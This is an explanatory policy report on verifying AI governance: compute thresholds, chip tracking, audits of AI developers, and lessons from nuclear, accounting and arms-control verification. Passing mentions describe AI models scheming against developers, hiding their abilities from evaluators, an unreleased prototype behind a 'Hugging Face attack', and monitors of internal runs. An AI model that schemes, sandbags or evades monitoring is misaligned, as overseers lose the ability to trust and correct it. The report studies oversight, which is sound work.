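The two estimates agree reasonably well when a developer reports its figures honestly. In 2024, Meta published enough about its Llama 3.1 model for anyone to calculate the training compute both ways. The model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The 30.8 million chip-hours Meta reported give about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of peak, which is 16% higher.

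Two honest developers can get very different totals if they count differently. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model used only 40 billion per token, its training would take a tenth as many operations, and it would fall below the EU threshold. A chip's peak speed also roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts either estimation method and asks for a result accurate to within 30%, which is about as much accuracy as it could reasonably require.

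Electricity use is a cruder check. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. If each of the 20,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site uses about 670,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Nobody can hide that from the power company, but a climate simulation might use as much, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but the people running those workloads weren't trying to fool it.

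### Why the training total is getting less informative

The formula with the 6 describes the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now do much more than that, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. If the example model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them, the writing takes 2 operations per parameter per token and the learning takes another 6. That adds 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 44% of the original total. Chips are usually less busy while a model is writing, so the 40% in the hardware estimate also becomes a guess, and the comparison between the two methods becomes less precise.

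Distillation means training a small model on the output of a large one. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes only 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model may gain much of the large model's ability, which its own compute total does not reflect.

Companies also build on older models. California's threshold counts the computing power used for both the original training and later changes, but a company that starts from downloaded weights may not know how much the original training used.

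A model can also perform better without further training if it uses more computation at run time, for example by reasoning for longer before answering or by making a hundred attempts and picking the best. A declaration filed at the end of training cannot capture this improvement. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning still take a lot of chips, so a count of installed chips may stay useful for longer than the total computation for any single training run.

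### What crossing a threshold triggers

| | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | In force |
| California | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; one with over $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework | In force |
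| 2023 US order: models | 10^26 operations | Developers had to report training plans, protection of the weights and safety test results to the Commerce Department | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| 2023 US order: data centers | 10^20 FLOP per second, with fast internal networking | Owners had to report the location and total computing power | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

A developer whose model is above the EU threshold can still argue that the model doesn't pose large-scale risks. The developer must document its training compute and show the Commission the figure on request.

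California uses training compute only to decide which developers its law covers. The law doesn't require developers to report the figure to the state. A company that estimates that training its model took 0.9 × 10^26 operations can conclude that the law doesn't apply and say nothing, and officials would have no declaration to question.

The 2023 order went furthest in collecting actual numbers because it covered data centers as well as models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. The department had also proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report any that trained large models, but it had not finished that rule either. No general federal duty to declare training runs has replaced these measures. The June 2026 order on early access relies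 on a hacking test instead of a compute figure.

Ansari treats the 2023 order as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, though untested against companies that want to deceive. That seems a little generous, because the system lasted about a year and never got permanent rules.

### Registries, location checks and customer checks

A chip registry would record each advanced chip's serial number, owner and location, and every transfer. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs, propose a global one. Nothing like it exists. The closest legislation is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill in Congress. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman, a blogger with no legal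 training, argues that the record should be compulsory because a future treaty might need it. This is a good point, since it would be hard to trace earlier chips if the registry started late. The bill also wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where the leading American developers do much of their training.

The bill's main requirement is that exported chips have a mechanism for detecting diversion. The Commerce Department could choose among on-site audits, certificates from companies and location checks. For a location check, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in fiber-optic cable travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers from the server. A smuggler can't make a distant chip seem closer, because they can only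 delay the reply.

The industry's public and private views on the feasibility of chip tracking seem to differ. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Rep. Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review interview. The staff put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so the claim rests on the word of one of the bill's supporters. Still, Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence that monitors customers' chips and could indicate which country they are in. The tool is optional, however, so smugglers presumably won't use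 it.

The Chip Security Act had wide support but was not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that the committee advanced it on March 26, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gives the vote as 42–0. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). In mid-November lawmakers were still considering whether to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the final text, which Rehman expected in December. Commerce would then have a year to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman estimated that improved mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years.

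Location checks don't help when a customer in another country uses a chip over the internet. A binding rule on this took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that was already doing so has 90 days to get a license.

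The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The chip from the training example, at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 16,000. The limit is therefore 750 such chips, which would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations at 40% of their peak speed.

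To apply this rule, data center operators have to find out who ultimately owns each customer and add up what those customers use across any sites that are linked to work as one. A customer might get around the rule by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Ansari sees the same weakness in all customer checks, because each cloud company sees only what a customer uses on its own systems. Closing that gap would require someone with the right to see every provider's figures, and no one currently has that right.

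Chips that count their own operations would be neater. Nvidia's H100 chips already have such counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner can get at them through the chip's basic software. Ansari describes a sturdier design, in which up to 10,000 small security circuits spread across a chip would take up less than 1% of its area. No working prototype exists. He cites estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough data centers have the new chips, so a government that ordered the work today could not rely on them until the early 2030s at best.

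### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

Many proposals for compute accounting borrow from nuclear safeguards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. Several of them treat advanced chips as the counterpart of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Both are scarce and essential inputs.

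Nuclear material accountancy works much like stock-taking in a warehouse:

1. The operator of a plant divides it into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one.
2. At intervals, usually about once a year, staff measure all the material that is there.
3. The national authority sends the figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
4. The agency's inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own books and take measurements themselves.

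The result is a number called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

If an area starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should hold 105 kg. If staff find 103 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kg. The IAEA judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

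A gap in the accounts doesn't prove theft, because material sticks to pipes and measurements are imprecise. A large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai plant had produced 206 kg less plutonium than its records implied, about 3% of the total over 25 years. Officials attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay, and nobody found evidence of a diversion. Inspectors also use seals and cameras because accounting alone can't settle such cases.

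The arithmetic would be useless if operators could refuse to show their records, so the system needs legal duties on both states and companies. Safeguards agreements require governments to maintain a national accounting system and admit international inspectors, and governments impose duties on the plants to meet these requirements. The accounting covers only declared material, a weakness that governments later tried to fix with broader inspection rights.

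Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but the count is less informative. Each chip has a serial number, and chips don't leave residue in pipes as plutonium does. If a data center's records list 24,000 chips and inspectors find 23,400, they can identify the 600 that are missing. But they can't tell by looking at the other 23,400 whether those chips spent the year on weather forecasts or on a secret training run. A forbidden customer can also use the chips remotely, while they stay in the building.

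A significant quantity of chips would also keep changing as chips get faster, while eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was fifty years ago. At 40% of peak performance, about 7,900 of the chips in the example could perform 10^26 operations in a year. About 1,600 chips five times as fast could do the same.

Critics of the analogy, whom Hatz also reviews, add that AI has uses throughout the economy and that private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful for showing where two cases differ. Here the main difference is that the amount of hardware someone holds doesn't reveal how they use it. A chip registry can show that hardware is missing, but only logs or bills can show what the remaining chips were used for.

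### Agreeing on a method, and making people declare

Standards bodies and institutes could probably settle the counting method without any legal duty, because everyone gains from knowing whether a "training run" includes reinforcement learning and which number format is used to measure a chip's peak performance. But the method can favor some developers. A developer whose model uses a tenth of its parameters at a time would rather count only those, since that may decide whether a law applies to it. An expert group can draft the rules, but once legal duties depend on the total, a regulator has to decide which version applies. The Commission's guidelines are a reasonable model because the Commission can revise them without new legislation.

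Voluntary declarations of training compute have worked badly. OpenAI stopped disclosing model size and training compute with GPT-4 in 2023, citing competition and safety. Meta published its figures for a model whose weights it was giving away, so it had less to protect. The companies with the most advanced models have the most reason to withhold their figures, which are the ones a regulator would most want.

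Cloud companies and chip sellers may be willing to report, but their customers expect confidentiality and often have contracts that guarantee it. A legal duty to report would release them from that promise and bind their competitors too. This duty is also more valuable than one on developers, because without an independent figure, a developer's own declaration can't be checked.

The first objection is that thresholds become outdated quickly. Training compute for the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest model crosses today will cover models a sixteenth as large as the leader in two years. Epoch AI, a research group, counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, before the EU's duties had taken effect. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so the same threshold can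 be too low to single out the leading models and too high to cover an efficient but dangerous one.

Ansari notes that some researchers want the EU to move its threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Commission can already change the threshold without a new act of Parliament. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. This would help, but it would make the threshold depend on capability tests, and regulators chose compute partly to avoid them. It's probably best to use a compute threshold to decide whom to ask for information, and to use test results to decide what safeguards a model needs. An outdated threshold would then make some companies fill out an unnecessary form, which is a much smaller mistake than an unnecessary ban.

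Trade secrets are the more serious worry. A rival that learned a company's parameter and token counts would know how it was spending its money, and could guess from rising chip-hours when its next model was due. A registry of chip locations would also interest thieves and foreign armies. Foreign buyers are already suspicious of the chips themselves. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and shut-off features, and Nvidia denied that its chips had them.

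A government can collect less than the full record. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without seeing the customer's code or data. Developers could report in broad ranges and keep the exact figures available for an examiner. This protects companies' information from competitors fairly well. But a foreign government may regard any count of its chips as military intelligence, so national reporting laws could work for years before countries are willing to exchange the results.

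## Auditing what companies say about themselves

In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. The evaluator METR read the private version, calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

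The public statement was not false, and no test of a model would have exposed the problem. Exposing it took someone who could compare what the company published with what it knew. An audit makes this comparison, which is harder than checking a compute figure because there is usually no cloud bill or meter reading to check a safety claim against.

### What an auditor examines

An audit starts from something the company has said or promised, whereas a capability test measures what a model can do. The auditor may check whether the evidence supports a claim, whether internal controls work (for example, whether an alert reaches someone who can stop the run), or whether the company followed its own safety framework when it released a model.

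These questions matter most for failures that happen before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has an interest in this conclusion because it wants evaluators to work inside companies, but the timing of the attack supports it.

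An audit can also find that a company's conclusion is right but its evidence is inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists nonpublic evidence that METR had from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

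### Four choices that decide what an audit is worth

An auditor's findings depend on who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see, and who controls publication. The first two affect whether the auditor wants to report bad news. Suppose that reporting a bad result honestly would lose the auditor future work worth V. If the auditor hides the result, there is a chance q that somebody re-checks the audit, and being caught costs L. An auditor who cares only about money stays honest when

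qL ≥ V.

If a client brings in $200,000 of profit a year and would otherwise stay for five years, V is $1 million. If one audit in twenty is re-checked, being caught would have to cost the auditor at least $20 million. But if the company can neither choose nor drop its auditor, V is close to zero and an occasional re-check is enough.

Refusing payment does not fully solve this. A nonprofit whose reputation depends on what it learns inside AI companies still needs access to them, and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite it back.

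Access and publication determine what an honest auditor can achieve. An auditor who sees only the documents a company picks can't rule out worse ones. If only the company reads the findings, it can ignore them without consequence.

### The arrangements of late 2026

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that a METR team had "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms.

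A month later, OpenAI, the other leading American developer, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behavior, and Goodfire analyzes what happens inside models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Both developers had signed the September accord, which calls for outside auditors.

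Illinois is the first US state to make such audits compulsory. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and approves the individuals Transluce sends | Presumably the developer, but the auditor must be independent |
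| Who pays? | METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Presumably the developer |
| What access? | Internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors; staff may talk freely | Selected models, records and staff, different for each assessor | Compulsory yearly audit |
| Who controls publication? | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories | Assessors publish; OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information | Governed by state law as well as the auditor's contract |

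The Illinois column describes a duty that nobody has had to perform yet. The other two columns describe arrangements already in use, and Anthropic's is clearly the more open of the two.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

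The limits on what assessors may publish are just as important:

- Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only about released models. An unreleased prototype did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so this rule could keep the most important findings private.
- Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.
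- OpenAI's principles for assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports. This is normal practice for security flaws, where publishing early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored an alert.

The four agreements also differ in purpose. METR sets its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this arrangement to contract work.

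### What the evaluators have published

The OpenAI agreements are too new to judge by results. Transluce's six weeks of work were due to start in early December, and Apollo has planned four months.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised if the rate had been 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

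Readers can check only part of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. The published evidence includes an estimate, based on Anthropic's benchmark scores, that progress had become 1.9 times as fast. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. Outsiders can debate which estimate is better, but they can't see the internal data that persuaded METR.

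These redactions went well beyond the October announcement's "narrow categories", which included customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. The terms may have differed because the work began in August, two months before the announcement. The next report will be a better test of the new terms.

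A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that it could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. A voluntary audit gives a legislature no power to compel disclosure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic.

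METR did publish conclusions that were awkward for its host. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Companies also don't always redact heavily. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that none of them had removed anything important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted. How much a company redacts probably depends on how close the subject is to its trade secrets, and research speed is very close to them.

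In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The November reports are evidence against the idea that METR goes easy on its friends, but they don't address Anthropic's power to withdraw METR's authority.

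### When the polluter hires the auditor

The best evidence on auditor selection and payment comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, a court order has required polluting plants there to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed several things at once:

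1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. According to independent measurements, 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if the auditors had chosen values that would pass.

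Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Many auditors worked under both the old and new systems, and they reported more honestly under the new one. So the difference can't be due only to the experiment attracting better auditors.

The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest reports gave the regulator better information, but it already had the power to act. Without that power, the plants might have changed much less.

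Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fee or the re-checks. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging a safety case. An engineer can take a second reading from a chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is hiding its abilities. Re-checking an AI audit would often mean reviewing the same records, which is possible only if the company has kept them.

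Gujarat's audits were compulsory throughout. The law had created a large market for audits, and companies paid auditors for the results they wanted.

### Accountants before and after Enron

Companies that sell shares to the American public have needed outside auditors since the 1930s, and for most of that time the accounting profession policed itself. Large firms reviewed one another's work. This system failed publicly in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the previous year, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Around the time of the collapse, Andersen received a clean review from another large firm, Deloitte.

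Congress replaced self-regulation by auditors with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body supervised by the SEC, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Every firm that audits a listed company must register with the Board. The Board writes auditing standards, which need the SEC's approval. It inspects the largest firms every year and the rest at least once every three years, and it can demand documents, impose fines and bar firms or individuals from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee.

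The act compromises on the four choices. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers whose accounts are being audited, now hires the auditor, but the company still pays. The auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting. Misleading the auditor is a crime, and the auditor's opinion appears in the company's annual filing. Congress was more protective of the auditors themselves, since the Board keeps its criticism of an audit firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

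Public inspection seems to have improved audits. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could inspect some of their auditors, but some foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to surprising earnings figures once the auditor became subject to inspection, which suggests they trusted the figures more.

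Many audits are still poor. In 2023 the Board's staff found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits examined. The rate fell to 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. KPMG also found a way around the inspections. Former Board employees gave it confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and its staff revised their files before the inspectors came. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

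As in accounting before 2002, AI companies choose their own evaluators, and nobody with legal power inspects the evaluators' work. Accounting oversight failed even though accountants had agreed methods and decades of practice, which AI evaluators lack.

### Libor: asking banks about themselves

Libor was an interest rate calculated from banks' own estimates of what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. A panel of large banks in London submitted these estimates every working day. For the US dollar rate in the late 2000s, a trade association collected 16 estimates, discarded the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the rest. More than $300 trillion of loans and other contracts depended on Libor. No outsider routinely compared a bank's estimates with what it actually paid.

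Discarding the extremes did not make the rate safe from manipulation. If a bank in the middle group lowered its answer by 0.08 percentage points and stayed in that group, the published rate fell by 0.01 points. On a $10 billion contract that paid out according to a three-month rate, this was worth

$10 billion × 0.0001 × ¼ = $250,000.

Traders therefore asked colleagues to adjust the answers. In the 2008 crisis, some banks had another motive, since admitting they could borrow only at a high rate would have made them look close to failure. Journalists raised doubts that year, but the first large penalty, against Barclays, came in 2012. Authorities in several countries eventually collected about $9 billion from banks, including $2.5 billion from Deutsche Bank in 2015.

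Britain first tried to improve the reporting by making Libor submissions a regulated activity and manipulation a specific crime from 2013. But lending between banks had fallen so much that even honest submissions involved a lot of guesswork, and regulators decided to replace the rate. Most versions of Libor ended in 2021, and banks made their last submissions for the dollar rate in June 2023. The American replacement, SOFR, is based on actual overnight loans, usually worth more than a trillion dollars a day.

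The question's vagueness also made punishment difficult. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court overturned the convictions of two traders because the judges had wrongly told juries that an answer influenced by the bank's trading interests could not be honest. The juries should have decided whether the answer was a genuine opinion.

A company's statement that its safeguards are "adequate" has the same weakness. A statement that monitors covered 98% of internal runs in March and that staff reviewed every serious alert within an hour is much more useful, because an auditor can check it against the system logs. Auditors can't settle every safety question with logs, but a claim that no evidence could disprove is of little use to them.

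### The case for starting without a law

The lack of settled methods is a problem for anyone who wants to make AI audits compulsory. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works for METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough to support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that no settled method can measure whether a model would try to seize control. She wants investigators to develop hypotheses and publish as much of the evidence as they can. That would let competitors copy good practices, let outside scientists join the argument, and expose evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to companies.

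This is a convincing argument against writing detailed audit methods into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring companies to open their records, because the investigations Cotra wants need that access. The November report also shows how far a voluntary arrangement can fall short of her standard, even when the evaluator shares it.

Auditors are scarce as well. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and about 27 person-weeks of work, mainly on one question. Ten questions of similar size at each of six developers would take about 1,650 person-weeks a year, or about 35 people working full time. These auditors would need to understand frontier training and have no stake in the companies, but most of the people who understand it best work at those companies. Illinois's delay until 2028 gives auditors some time to train, and voluntary pilots are a good way to do it.

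But a company can stop whenever it likes, as the investment banks could under the SEC's opt-in program. OpenAI pulled back slightly when it replaced "employee-like access" with a list of approved people and records. Three safety employees whom OpenAI fired have said they feared it was backing away from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. These events don't prove that OpenAI was punishing anyone for a finding, but evaluators elsewhere will have noticed them.

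### Which of the four choices need law

Auditors' access to companies needs legal backing most urgently. A regulator should be able to require a company to admit an auditor, keep the relevant records and let staff speak without prior approval. The company should not be able to end the audit because it dislikes the results. Evaluators can continue to work out the methods, much as accountants follow standards that a specialist body can revise.

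The law should set a minimum for what companies disclose from an audit. Some secrets deserve protection, but the law could guarantee that the public sees the auditor's conclusion and a description of what the company removed, and that a public authority receives the complete report. At OpenAI, Transluce's unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's managers, but it has no duty to the public.

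Who chooses and pays the auditors is a less urgent question while a few nonprofits work without fees and publish their terms. It will become urgent once a law requires every large developer to obtain an audit, because auditors will then compete for the business and developers will have reason to choose lenient ones. Random assignment may not be practical with so few qualified auditors, some of whom know only one kind of test. A regulator could instead approve a list of auditors, choose from it for each audit, and pay them from a levy on developers. If Illinois lets companies choose and pay their own auditors, its audits in 2028 will start with the same weakness that let Gujarat's factories pass.

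## Checking that states keep an agreement

A court can order a company to open its records, but nobody can order the Chinese or American government to do so. Inspectors can enter a country only if its government agrees, and the government can later withdraw its consent. Arms control negotiators have worked under this constraint since the 1950s, so there is a long record of what inspectors can learn about a state that wants to hide something.

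### Five steps, and how each can fail

Checking a treaty usually runs from a declaration to a response:

1. Each state declares what it has and where. Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013 but left some of them out.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and compare them with the declaration. They did this in Iraq in the 1980s while the weapons program went on in buildings that Iraq had not declared.
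3. Inspectors and intelligence agencies look for undeclared activity, using satellites, informers and visits to suspect sites. The Soviet Union hid research on germ weapons in institutes that also did civilian work.
4. Somebody judges whether the evidence amounts to a breach. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the argument lasted until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.
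5. The other states respond. In 1993 nuclear inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false and asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

A state that plans to cheat will look for the weakest check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a rule of thumb that the chance of catching a violation is about equal to the chance of catching it at the easiest check to evade. Suppose inspectors would catch 90% of misuse at declared data centers but find only 20% of secret ones. A cheating state would build a secret one and be caught 20% of the time, even if inspectors raised the 90% to 99%.

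Using several methods to search for the same hidden site raises the chance of finding it. If three independent methods each have a 40% chance of finding a secret data center, at least one succeeds 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The real figure is lower because the methods aren't fully independent: a state careful enough to hide from satellites will also vet its staff.

### Germ weapons and chemical weapons

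The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or keeping germ weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia made the only such complaint, in 2022, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and expanded its germ weapons program at about the same time. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments had suspicions but learned the program's scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

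In 1995 members began negotiating a protocol to add checks. States would have declared facilities such as vaccine plants and high-security laboratories, inspectors would have visited a random selection, and members could have requested investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed because they required consensus. Russia, China and Iran also had unmet demands and might not have accepted the text either.

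American officials said the visits would rarely catch a cheater but would expose companies' trade secrets and the country's own research on defenses. They had a point about detection, because equipment that grows harmless bacteria can also grow anthrax, and staff can sterilize it before visitors arrive. A Pentagon agency had recently built a small germ plant from commercially available parts to see whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed. That project, which journalists revealed in September 2001, was the kind of defensive research the government did not want inspectors to see.

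Visits can still be useful. In January 1991, British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites and left convinced that the Soviet Union had an offensive program, despite their hosts' efforts to hide it. Pasechnik had told them what to look for, which visitors without his information would not have known.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has most of what the older treaty lacks. Members declare their weapons and any plant that handles certain chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. The inspectors verified the destruction of the world's entire declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes, and the United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023. By 2016 they had carried out more than 6,000 inspections in 86 countries. In a normal year they visit about 240 industrial plants.

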